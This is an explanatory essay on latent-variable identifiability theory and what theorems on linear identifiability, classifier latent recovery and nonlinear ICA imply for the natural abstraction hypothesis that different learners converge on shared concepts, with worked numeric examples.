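# What latent identifiability theory implies for convergent abstractions across learners

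## What identifiability means and what the convergence claim says

A statistical model is identifiable if knowing the exact probability distribution of the data would leave only one possible setting of the model's hidden parts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds and machines end up with much the same concepts. It comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The theory of identifiability is much older than the hypothesis, but both concern whether two systems that learn from the same world and predict it equally well must also describe it with the same internal variables.

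### Latent variables, model classes and data regimes

A learner is any system that fits a model to data: a neural network, an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a person. The observables are the variables the learner can see and predict, e.g. the pixels of an image. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in the learner's model that it does not observe but that helps to explain the observables. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use gene expression as an example. The observables there are the measured activity levels of many genes in a cell, and the latents are the biological processes that raise or lower whole groups of genes together. They write the model as

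x = f(z) + ε

where x stands for the observables, z for the latents, f for the function that turns latents into observables, and ε for noise. The learner knows neither f nor the distribution of z. It starts with a set F of functions it is able to consider and a set P of distributions it is able to consider for the latents, and the two sets together make up its model class. In classical factor analysis F contains only linear maps and P, typically, only Gaussian distributions. In a deep generative model F can be enormously larger.

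The data regime is the kind of data the learner gets. This may be single samples, pairs of views of the same object, samples from several environments, labeled samples, or samples taken after an intervention on the system, as when a biologist disables one gene and measures the rest.

*Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) defines a model as identifiable if any two parameter settings Θ and Θ′ that give the same distribution p(x) over the observables also give the same joint distribution p(x, z) over observables and latents. A learner that merely lists its latents in another order would usually violate this definition, so theorists relax it to identifiability up to an equivalence. This requires that whenever two models in the class give the same p(x), a transformation of some stated kind turns the latents of one into the latents of the other. The transformation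 might be a reordering, a change of scale, or any invertible linear map (linear identifiability, which the next section takes up). Models that cannot be distinguished under the data regime form an equivalence class. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with colour, which one model may store as RGB values and another as HSV coordinates while both produce identical images.

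Moran and Aragam also show how to determine the size of the equivalence class. For any invertible map m on the latents, replacing z with m(z) and f with a function that first undoes m and then applies f leaves the observables unchanged. If the new function is still in F and the new latent distribution is still in P, the data cannot distinguish the new model from the original. With no restriction on F or P, this holds for every invertible m, so the latents are almost entirely undetermined. Whether variables are identifiable therefore depends on the model class and the data regime, not on the world alone.

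### Two Gaussian factors and their rotation

The smallest example of failed identifiability has two latents. Suppose pupils sit a verbal test and a numerical test, and a first learner explains the scores by verbal skill s₁ and numerical skill s₂. The skills are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores, measured from the average, are x₁ = 2s₁ and x₂ = 2s₂.

A second learner uses a different pair of latents:

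t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

One might call them overall ability and tilt towards words. They are the old axes turned by 45 degrees, with one of them reflected. t₁ and t₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So t₁ and t₂ are independent standard Gaussians, with the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. The second learner writes the scores as x₁ = √2·t₁ + √2·t₂ and x₂ = √2·t₁ − √2·t₂. Each score has variance 2 + 2 = 4 and their covariance is 2 − 2 = 0, as for the first learner.

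A pupil who scores 2 on both tests has skills (1, 1) in the first model, meaning she is fairly good at both, and (1.41, 0) in the second, meaning she is strong overall with no tilt. The two models assign the same probability to every possible set of scores, so data from a million more pupils would not distinguish them. The same is true for rotations by any other angle, which gives a continuum of models with equal likelihood. Because a learner can succeed completely at prediction while its latents remain arbitrary, Moran and Aragam distinguish density estimation (getting p(x) right) from parameter estimation (getting f and z right).

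They name two remedies, restricting the model or using richer data. Restricting the model works here if the factors are not Gaussian. Let s₁ and s₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then t₁ is √2, 0 or −√2, and t₂ is 0 whenever t₁ is √2 or −√2. The rotated pair is still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a learner whose model class requires independent latents cannot use it. In linear models without noise, independent non-Gaussian latents are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. This is a classical theorem of independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals.

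Richer data can resolve the ambiguity between the two models even when the factors are Gaussian. Suppose someone coaches the pupils only in vocabulary, which raises s₁ by 1. In the second model, this raises t₁ and t₂ by about 0.71 each. If both learners assume that each intervention changes only one latent, they can rule out the rotated model. In each case, the learners need a shared assumption, about independence or about interventions, to remove an ambiguity that the original scores alone leave in place.

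### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) begins with an example from physics. A box of bouncing balls has a vast number of microscopic details, but chaos soon makes nearly all of them useless for predicting anything far away. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful. Wentworth expects most physical systems to behave this way, so that the information relevant far away is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself".

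Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim about physical systems just given. Human-compatibility says that the low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. Convergence says that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries". He treats the first two as empirical and calls convergence more mathematical. Ideally, he thinks, it should rest on theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he was not yet sure what those theorems should state. Identifiability theorems are an obvious candidate.

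Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split the hypothesis differently. They separate a universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from a redundant information hypothesis, which is a proposal about how to describe those abstractions mathematically (natural latents, treated further on, belong with it). The universality hypothesis has four subclaims:

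- Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. Different systems may track a rotating gear's angular position, its speed, its mass or its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
- The space of these abstractions is roughly discrete. A system could in principle track a mixture such as a × speed + b × temperature, and by varying a and b one would get a continuous family of slightly different concepts. The subclaim is that real systems hardly ever do this.
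- Most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples once snow appears.
- Humans and machine learning models both use natural abstractions.

In the Gaussian example, the two learners of the test scores hold exactly the same information, since anyone who knows t₁ and t₂ can compute s₁ and s₂. The example is therefore consistent with the subclaim that learners draw on a common stock of information. The discreteness subclaim fails, because each rotation angle gives another pair of latents, arbitrarily close to the last, and all of them fit the data equally well. Chan, Lang and Jenner concede that natural abstractions will not be perfectly discrete, because values and environments differ, but they say the claim implies very little ambiguity. The ambiguity in the Gaussian example is large, since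 it covers the full circle of rotations.

### The argument from identifiability to convergence

Anyone who wants to derive convergence from an identifiability theorem needs an argument of the following form.

1. Both learners are in the theorem's model class.
2. Both have the data regime that the theorem requires.
3. Both reach the same distribution over the observables.
4. The theorem's equivalence class is narrow enough for any two latents related by it to count as the same concept.

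Therefore the latents of the two learners agree.

The argument is valid, and the later sections test its premises one by one. Some points about how the premises work belong here.

Premise 1 requires one class that contains both learners, and a separate identifiable class for each is not enough. Moran and Aragam describe an old remedy for the rotation problem, which is to allow only triangular models. In these, the first observable depends only on the first latent, the second observable on the first two latents, and so on. Suppose two test scores have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and ignore noise. A learner that puts the verbal score first must write x₁ = a₁ and x₂ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. A learner that puts the numerical score first must write x₂ = b₁ and x₁ = 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂. If the diagonal coefficients must be positive, each learner has exactly one solution. Both models are identifiable and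 fit perfectly, but the learners disagree, because a₁ is the verbal score and b₁ is the numerical score, and the two correlate at only 0.6. Of the premises, this one has the least support for a person and a neural network, since nobody wrote down their assumptions in advance.

The requirement that both learners reach the same distribution is an idealisation, because real learners have finite data and do not reach the global optimum of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Reizinger and colleagues note that identifiability results, with few exceptions, assume both infinite data and a global optimum.

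How narrow an equivalence class must be is partly a matter of judgement. Reordering latents or flipping their signs seems harmless, but an arbitrary linear map would let one learner's "speed" correspond to another's blend of speed and temperature. Even an exactly identified latent need not be a concept that people would recognise. Moran and Aragam mention principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

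*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) examines a theorem applied to experiments where one of its premises fails. The hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues (2024), is that networks converge on a shared representation as they grow more capable. JEPA is a method that trains a network to predict its own representation of one view of an input from another view. The theorem derives agreement between representations up to a single rotation, but it requires a spectral gap, which means roughly that some features of the world carry over from one view to the other more reliably than the rest. If both views always come from the same underlying state, every feature carries over perfectly and the gap disappears. Every function of the state whose outputs have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation then minimises the loss. The note concludes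 that the theorem does not apply to the experiments.

If a premise fails, agreement is no longer guaranteed, but learners may still agree. Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure might settle on the same member of a large equivalence class for reasons that no identifiability theorem covers. Reizinger and colleagues count initialisation and learning dynamics among the factors that current theory does not cover. Evidence that learners agree is therefore compatible with non-identifiability, but the agreement then needs another explanation.

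### Agreement between learners and truth about the world

The conclusion of the four-premise argument is that two learners agree with each other. Writers often go on to make the stronger claim that a learner has recovered the factors that generated the data. Reizinger and colleagues call agreement between learners relative identifiability and recovery of the true factors absolute identifiability. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, make nearly the same distinction under other names. Their statistical identifiability means that independent training runs of one model give the same representation up to a simple transformation and a small error. Their structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latents behind the data. Relative identifiability allows the two learners to be different networks,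 whereas statistical identifiability is defined over repeated runs of a single model. This difference matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because the hypothesis is about different learners.

If two learners each recover the true latents up to a transformation, their latents also match each other up to a transformation. Suppose h₁ maps one learner's latents to the true ones, and h₂ does the same for another learner. Then applying h₁ followed by the inverse of h₂ maps the first learner's latents to the second's.

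The definition of identifiability by itself covers only pairs of learners. To relate a learner's latents to the world's, we must also assume that the world belongs to the model class, meaning that it draws its latents u from a distribution in P and turns them into observables with a function in F. A learner that matches p(x) exactly then has the same distribution over observables as the world, so by that definition its latents are u up to the stated transformation.

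The triangular model shows how far agreement and truth can come apart. Let two learners both put the verbal score first. Both arrive at a₁ = x₁ and a₂ = (x₂ − 0.6x₁)/0.8, and they agree to the last decimal. But suppose the scores really arose from one general ability u, plus separate luck e₁ and e₂ on the day of each test, all three independent standard Gaussians:

x₁ = √0.6·u + √0.4·e₁ and x₂ = √0.6·u + √0.4·e₂

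Each score again has variance 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the correlation is again 0.6. The learners fit the scores perfectly and will continue to do so however many pupils sit the tests. Yet neither learner has a latent that corresponds to u. The world has three latents and a common cause, but the learners' model class contains no model with that structure, and they could not discover this from the scores.

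Nelson and colleagues need more assumptions to recover the true latents than to show agreement. To show agreement up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with some error, they assume that the network's outputs are themselves identifiable and that there is a bound on how much its later layers stretch or shrink distances. To recover the true latents, they also assume that these are independent and non-Gaussian, that the function generating the data from them is smooth, invertible and subject to a similar bound, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Some simple worlds satisfy the bound on the generating function. For example, when a white square slides across a black image, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distance in the image tracks distance moved. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are hard to test empirically.

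The two conclusions also need different evidence. A researcher can check agreement by comparing two trained networks, but to check truth directly she needs to know the generating factors, as Nelson and colleagues did with synthetic images. According to Reizinger and colleagues, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a claim about agreement, while most identifiability theorems concern recovery of an assumed true process. These theorems do imply agreement, but they rely on assumptions about the world that agreement may not require. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes the hypothesis on the grounds that similar internal structure in different models is not enough to show that they represent reality, since they may share a spurious correlation. The paper allows a more modest reading, in which models converge towards a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations.

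Wentworth's convergence sub-claim and the hope that people and AI systems could translate between each other's concepts both require only that different learners agree with each other. His abstractability sub-claim is about physical systems themselves, so no degree of similarity between two networks would establish it.

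## The case that identifiability theorems support convergence

For several of the most common ways of training a network, two networks that make exactly the same predictions provably have the same representation, up to a linear map. The case for convergence can start from this result because, where it applies, identical predictions are enough to explain why separately trained networks have matching representations, without invoking luck or shared quirks of architecture. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved it in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also expected representations to approach a stable set of solutions as architectures improve and datasets grow.

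### The linear identifiability theorem

The family contains every model that assigns probabilities to its outputs in this way:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is an input, such as the text so far, and y is an output, such as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network computes a vector f(x) of M numbers, called the embedding, and each output y has its own vector g(y) of M numbers, called the unembedding. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the score of output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a language model, f is the whole network up to its last layer and g is a lookup table. The family also includes BERT, which fills in missing words, standard image classifiers, and contrastive methods that pick the right image patch from among distractors.

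The embedding takes the place of the latents here. These models do not specify a distribution over x, so two of them have "the same distribution" when they give the same p(y|x) for every x and y.

The proof is short. In the version that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, it starts with two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) that have the same M and the same p(y|x). Pick a reference output y₀. For the first model,

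log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

because the denominator is the same for y and y₀ and cancels. The left-hand side depends only on the distribution, so it has the same value for both models:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Now pick M further outputs and write down this equation for each of them. Let L be the M × M matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the second model's matrix for the same outputs. The M equations together are

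Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

and if L is invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

A does not depend on x, so the same matrix converts the embeddings of all inputs. A must be invertible, because otherwise every f(x) would lie in a subspace of fewer than M dimensions, which Nielsen and colleagues rule out by assumption. The unembedding differences are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, which leaves their dot products with the embeddings, and hence every probability, unchanged.

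The readout prevents a network from transforming its latents arbitrarily while keeping the same fit, which an unrestricted model class would allow. The function f can be arbitrarily complicated, but it affects the output only through dot products with fixed vectors. If a network transformed its embedding nonlinearly, its readout would have to undo the transformation, and under the theorem's conditions a lookup table of vectors cannot do that. The proof does not depend on the internal workings of f, so a transformer and an older recurrent network with equal M and equal predictions would also have to agree. It also assumes nothing about how the world generates text, since its conclusion is only that the learners agree with each other.

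### An example with three outputs

Let M = 2 and the possible outputs be "cold", "warm" and "hot", with "cold" as the reference. In that order, the first network's unembeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second network's are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second network's unembedding for "cold" from its other two gives (1, 0) for "warm" and (1, 1) for "hot".

For the text "Coffee straight from the pot is", the first network computes the embedding (1, 2) and the second computes (1, 1). Relative to "cold", the first network gives "warm" a score of 1 and "hot" a score of 2. The second gives the same scores, since (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1 and (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 2. Both networks therefore assign 9% probability to "cold", 24% to "warm" and 67% to "hot". For "Coffee poured ten minutes ago is", the embeddings are (2, 0) and (2, −2). Both networks give "warm" a relative score of 2 and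 "hot" a relative score of 0, so "warm" gets 79% and the other two get just under 11% each.

Since L is the identity matrix in this example, A is L′ᵀ. It converts the second network's embeddings into the first's by keeping the first coordinate and replacing the second with the sum of the two. This turns (1, 1) into (1, 2) and (2, −2) into (2, 0). The same conversion must work for every other text, so if the second network computes (−2, −1) for a sentence about iced coffee, the first must compute (−2, −3).

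Some of the geometry differs between the networks. The two coffee embeddings are about 63 degrees apart in the first network and at right angles in the second. The second coordinate measures "hot" against "cold" in the first network but "hot" against "warm" in the second. However, anything one can read from one network with a linear probe, i.e. a weighted sum of the coordinates, one can also read from the other. For instance, "hot" against "cold" is the second coordinate in the first network and the sum of both coordinates in the second. If a concept is a direction in the embedding space, as many interpretability researchers suppose, every concept in one network has an exact counterpart in the other.

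### The diversity condition

The proof needs M outputs whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. K outputs give at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least M + 1. Language models easily have enough outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, while its embedding dimension, M, is on the order of thousands. Having enough outputs does not guarantee independence, but Roeder and colleagues argue that a failure is very unlikely, because training starts from random weights and exactly dependent differences have probability zero.

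Suppose diversity failed because the first network's unembeddings for "warm" and "hot" were (1, 0) and (2, 0). The second coordinate of the embedding would then not affect any prediction. One network could store sentence length there and another could store noise, and the two could still give the same probabilities.

Image classifiers often have too few classes for the theorem to constrain every dimension of their embeddings. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, but ResNet50, a widely used image network, has a 2,048-dimensional embedding. At most 999 of those dimensions can affect the relative scores, and the theorem does not constrain the other 1,049. For a ten-class classifier, it can constrain at most nine dimensions.

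### Recovering the factors behind the data

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, go beyond agreement between learners. They name the theorem of Roeder and colleagues as a possible explanation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but themselves prove the stronger result that an ordinary classifier recovers the generating factors up to a linear map if the data arise as follows:

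- There are finitely many classes, and each has a class vector v of length 1 in d dimensions. The class vectors are spread out enough for their differences to span the whole space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
- Every class is equally likely. Within a class, nature draws a latent vector z on the unit sphere with probability proportional to exp(κ v·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian cloud confined to the sphere, and a larger κ makes the cloud tighter.
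- A continuous function G turns z into the observation x and never sends two different latents to the same observation.

The network must also be continuous, output d numbers, and reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification.

At that minimum the network's class probabilities equal the true ones, so its log-odds must match the true log-odds for every z. Because the classes are equally likely, the true log-odds of class a against class b are κ(v_a − v_b)·z. The network's are f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). Setting the two equal gives the same equation as in the linear identifiability theorem, with the world in place of the second network. The world's "embedding" is κz and its "unembeddings" are the class vectors, so f(G(z)) must be a linear function of z. The assumptions above therefore specify what it would mean for the world to belong to a classifier's model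 class.

The result also extends the case for agreement to classifiers with different sets of classes. Such classifiers cannot have the same p(y|x), so the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not apply to them. But if both sets of classes satisfy the assumptions with the same latents and the same G, each network's embedding is linear in z, and the two embeddings are therefore linear in each other. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that, under their model of the data, almost any classification task will produce such an embedding. They prove a version for DIET, a method that needs no human labels. It treats each training image as its own class and trains the network to recognise altered copies of it. At the optimum, all images from the same underlying class have the same unembedding, so the network recovers those classes.

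To test the theorem, they generated latents, passed them through an invertible network to obtain observations, and trained classifiers on 1,000 samples. They then measured how well a linear function of the learned embedding predicts the true latents in new data. An R² of 100% means perfect prediction.

| Number of latents | Classes | Distribution within a class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
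| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 99.6% |

In the first five rows, the data satisfy the assumptions, so the score would be 100% at the global optimum with unlimited data. The drops to 82.1% and 65.5% come from finite samples and imperfect training. They are large for problems with only 5 or 20 latents, and natural images presumably have many more. In the last two rows, the data violate the assumption about the distribution. The Gaussian barely lowers the score, perhaps because the log-odds between two equally wide Gaussians are also linear in z, which is not true of Laplace distributions.

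Reizinger and colleagues also used DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known factors. They trained networks only to predict the category of the object, then tried to predict other factors linearly from the networks' representations. In a dataset of simple 3D shapes, the correlation between predicted and true viewing angle was 0.04 from raw pixels and 0.93 from a convolutional network. The theorem does not explain this result. These datasets combine every shape with every viewing angle, so the angle carries no information about the shape, and a perfect classifier could discard it. Something other than the optimum of the loss, possibly their architecture, must have led the networks to keep it.

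Photographs have no list of true latent factors to compare with. Reizinger and colleagues therefore used people's yes-or-no annotations of ImageNet pictures, and predicted most of these annotations from trained networks better than chance. A few, such as whether a picture is unusually dark, could be predicted just as well from raw pixels or untrained networks. The researchers concede that the annotations are probably not the true latent factors.

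### Next-token prediction and human concepts

Language models show regularities that look like shared concepts. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is nearly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two unembedding differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds of one word pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other pair in every context. This condition depends only on next-token probabilities, so if the pattern appears in one model, it must also appear in every other model with the same next-token distribution.

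Marconato and colleagues extend this to other linear patterns. For example, a linear probe on a text's embedding can predict how the model would answer if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a pattern lies in the part of the space that affects predictions, either all models with the same distribution have it or none do. The proof does not require the diversity condition or equal dimensions. It also does not depend on what the text means, and they note that strings of random characters could stand in the same parallel relation. They suspect that the patterns researchers find reflect regularities in human writing.

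Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, bring concepts into the mathematics. They suppose that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y, and that x and y are independent given the concepts. Write c for one complete configuration of all the concepts. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y)

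Average both sides over the configurations, weighting each by p(c|y), and subtract the same expression for a reference token y₀. The left-hand side becomes f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), as in the earlier proof. The right-hand side becomes a constant, plus a weighted sum of the terms log p(c|x), plus a remainder. Stacking M such equations and inverting the matrix of unembedding differences gives

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b

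where the bracket lists the log-probability of every configuration given the context. If this holds, two language models trained on the same text both carry a linear image of the same beliefs about concepts.

The approximation requires that the context and token together determine the concepts almost completely, and that p(c|y) differ little between tokens. Liu and colleagues find the second condition plausible because a token usually involves few concepts and a concept can produce many tokens. But the differences in p(c|y) are also the weights on the terms log p(c|x). Small differences therefore shrink these weighted terms as well as the remainder, so the remainder may still be large relative to them.

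Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ configurations, over a million, and A maps their log-probabilities to only a few thousand numbers. A therefore has no inverse, so "up to a linear map" is a weaker statement here than in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a more manageable form, in which the embedding is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have only forty of these log-probabilities.

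More importantly for convergence, the formula of Liu and colleagues does not single out human concepts. It depends on the list of configurations, not on how one divides a configuration into concepts. For example, two yes-or-no concepts, "past tense" and "plural", give four configurations. If we replace "plural" with "either past tense or plural, but not both", the same four configurations remain with the same probabilities, and the formula holds exactly as well as before. The theorem assumes that the concepts in the model are the human ones, and its proof gives no reason to prefer them.

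Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families. For each of 27 concepts, they took pairs of words that differ only in that concept, computed a direction from the differences between the words' embeddings, and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. Each classifier lined up with the direction of its own concept and much less with the others. This result fits the theorem but is a weak test of it, because a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to point along the difference between them, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

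Richer data can single out individual concepts. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a direction in latent space and suppose that the learner gets a general dataset plus others filtered by concept, e.g. only images of dark red objects. Under mild conditions, about n + 2 datasets are enough to identify n basic concepts up to their order, scale and zero point. This would rule out the mixtures that an arbitrary linear map permits. But whoever filters the data has already chosen the concepts. When Rajendran and colleagues turn to language models, they assume, rather than derive, that the models encode truthfulness linearly.

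### How much of the argument the theorems supply

The theorems most strongly support the premise about the data regime, one of the four in the argument for convergence. Developers already train networks on next-token prediction and classification, and language models easily satisfy the diversity condition. The results showing that learners also recover generating factors or concepts, rather than only agree with each other, require strong assumptions about the origin of the data, which nobody has verified for photographs or text.

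Roeder and colleagues show that many successful systems belong to the required model class. But their theorem compares two members of that class with the same M and the same set of outputs. Language models that split text into different tokens have different sets of outputs, so the theorem does not cover them, although Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens they share. Applying the theorem to people is harder still, because nobody has shown that human predictions take the form of a dot product between an embedding and a lookup table.

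The theorem also covers only the final layer. Applying any invertible function to an earlier layer leaves a network's predictions unchanged if the layers above undo it. Consistent with this, Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of four GPT-2 models resembled each other more than their earlier layers did, though the models differ in width and so fall outside the original theorem. A concept that a network uses in its middle layers but not in its final one may have no counterpart in another network with identical predictions.

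A linear map preserves enough for concepts to count as the same if they are directions that a probe can find, as in the coffee example, but not if particular axes are supposed to be special, since the theorem does not distinguish between directions.

None of the theorems shows that real learners reach the same distribution, and Marconato and colleagues explain why exact equality is doubtful even in principle. A model of this form gives every possible text a probability above zero, but some texts never occur in the real distribution, so no such model can match it exactly. Two good language models will at best be close to the real distribution and to each other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence, the usual measure of this closeness, does not guarantee similar embeddings.

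## The case that identifiability theorems undercut convergence

Every theorem in the previous section needs an assumption about the learner or its data, such as a readout made of dot products or a set of class labels. One can therefore also read them as evidence against convergence. If the latents are identifiable only under such assumptions, the data alone do not determine them, and learners with different assumptions are not guaranteed to agree, however well they predict.

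Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, stress that identifiability is a property of a probabilistic model, not of the method used to estimate it. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove the ambiguity in an unidentifiable model.

### A turn that grows with distance

In the example of the rotated test scores, the latents of the two learners differed by a single fixed rotation. The ambiguity is much larger when the decoder, the function from latents to observables, can be nonlinear. Suppose one learner explains its data as x = f(z₁, z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Now turn each point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance r from the origin:

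t₁ = z₁ cos r − z₂ sin r

t₂ = z₁ sin r + z₂ cos r

The point (1, 0) turns by 1 radian and goes to about (0.54, 0.84). The point (2, 0) turns by 2 radians and goes to about (−0.83, 1.82). A straight line from the origin becomes a spiral, so we call this transformation the swirl.

The swirl leaves the distribution unchanged, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. This is because the density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on r, which means the probability is spread evenly around every circle centred on the origin. The swirl turns all points on a circle by the same angle, so the probability stays evenly spread. The swirl is also reversible, because each point keeps its distance r, which determines the angle needed to turn it back. A second learner can therefore use t₁ and t₂ as its latents, with a decoder that first undoes the swirl and then applies f. Its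 distribution over the observables is exactly the same as the first learner's.

No linear map converts one learner's latents into the other's. A linear map that sent (1, 0) to (0.54, 0.84) would also send (2, 0) to (1.08, 1.68), which the actual conversion does not do. The best linear prediction of t₁ from z₁ and z₂ explains about 63% of the variance in t₁. If we instead turn each point by three times its distance, the figure falls to about 2%. A linear probe on one learner would then recover almost nothing of the other's latents, although each pair of latents still determines the other exactly.

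The linear identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues rules out such a swirl in a language model's final embedding, but not in its earlier layers.

### Independence is too weak an assumption

The classical theorem about independent non-Gaussian latents covers only noiseless linear models. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that it does not extend to nonlinear models with unrestricted mixing functions. Such models always have infinitely many solutions with independent latents, and these solutions differ by more than the order and scale of the latents.

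*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a well-known construction showing that independence alone does not determine the latents. For any two random variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. Suppose x₁ is a pupil's verbal score and x₂ is a correlated numerical score. Let g be the pupil's percentile on the numerical test among pupils with the same verbal score. At every verbal score these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so g is independent of the verbal score. One learner can use the verbal score and this percentile as its two independent latents. Another can use the numerical score and the pupil's verbal percentile among pupils with the same numerical score. Both learners assume independence and account for the scores perfectly, yet their latents differ. By this method any observed variable, even a single pixel of an image,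 could count as one of the independent factors behind the data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentanglement, which means giving each factor behind the data its own coordinate in the representation. For any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve their joint distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one almost everywhere. A representation that disentangles the old latents therefore entangles the new ones, and the observed data give no reason to prefer either set.

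The theorem also applies to non-Gaussian latents. If two latents are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, apply the swirl, and convert back. For example, the point (0.84, 0.50) converts to (1, 0), the swirl moves it to (0.54, 0.84), and converting back gives (0.71, 0.80). The new latents are again independent and uniform. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data.

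### Two unique answers that disagree

Theorists usually respond to such results by narrowing the model class until the answer is unique. This ensures agreement only between learners that narrow it in the same way. The triangular models discussed earlier could disagree because each learner put a different test first, which may seem arbitrary. But two learners can also disagree when both sets of assumptions look reasonable and neither singles out an observable.

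Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so both have variance 1. The observables are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. One learner uses independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes independent non-Gaussian latents and allows any invertible linear map from latents to observables. By the classical theorem, the learner recovers s₁ and s₂ up to order and scale.

The other learner uses principal component analysis (PCA). It assumes that its latents are uncorrelated and that their loadings are at right angles and of length 1. A latent's loadings are the list of coefficients with which it enters the observables. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The eigenvalues of this covariance matrix are (3 ± √5)/2, or about 2.62 and 0.38. Since they differ, the PCA learner's answer is unique up to order and sign:

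t₁ = 0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂ = 0.85s₁ + 1.38s₂

t₂ = −0.53x₁ + 0.85x₂ = −0.53s₁ + 0.32s₂

There are only four possible cases, and both learners give each a probability of one quarter.

| ICA latents (s₁, s₂) | Observables (x₁, x₂) | PCA latents (t₁, t₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.23, −0.20) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.53, −0.85) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.53, 0.85) |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−2.23, 0.20) |

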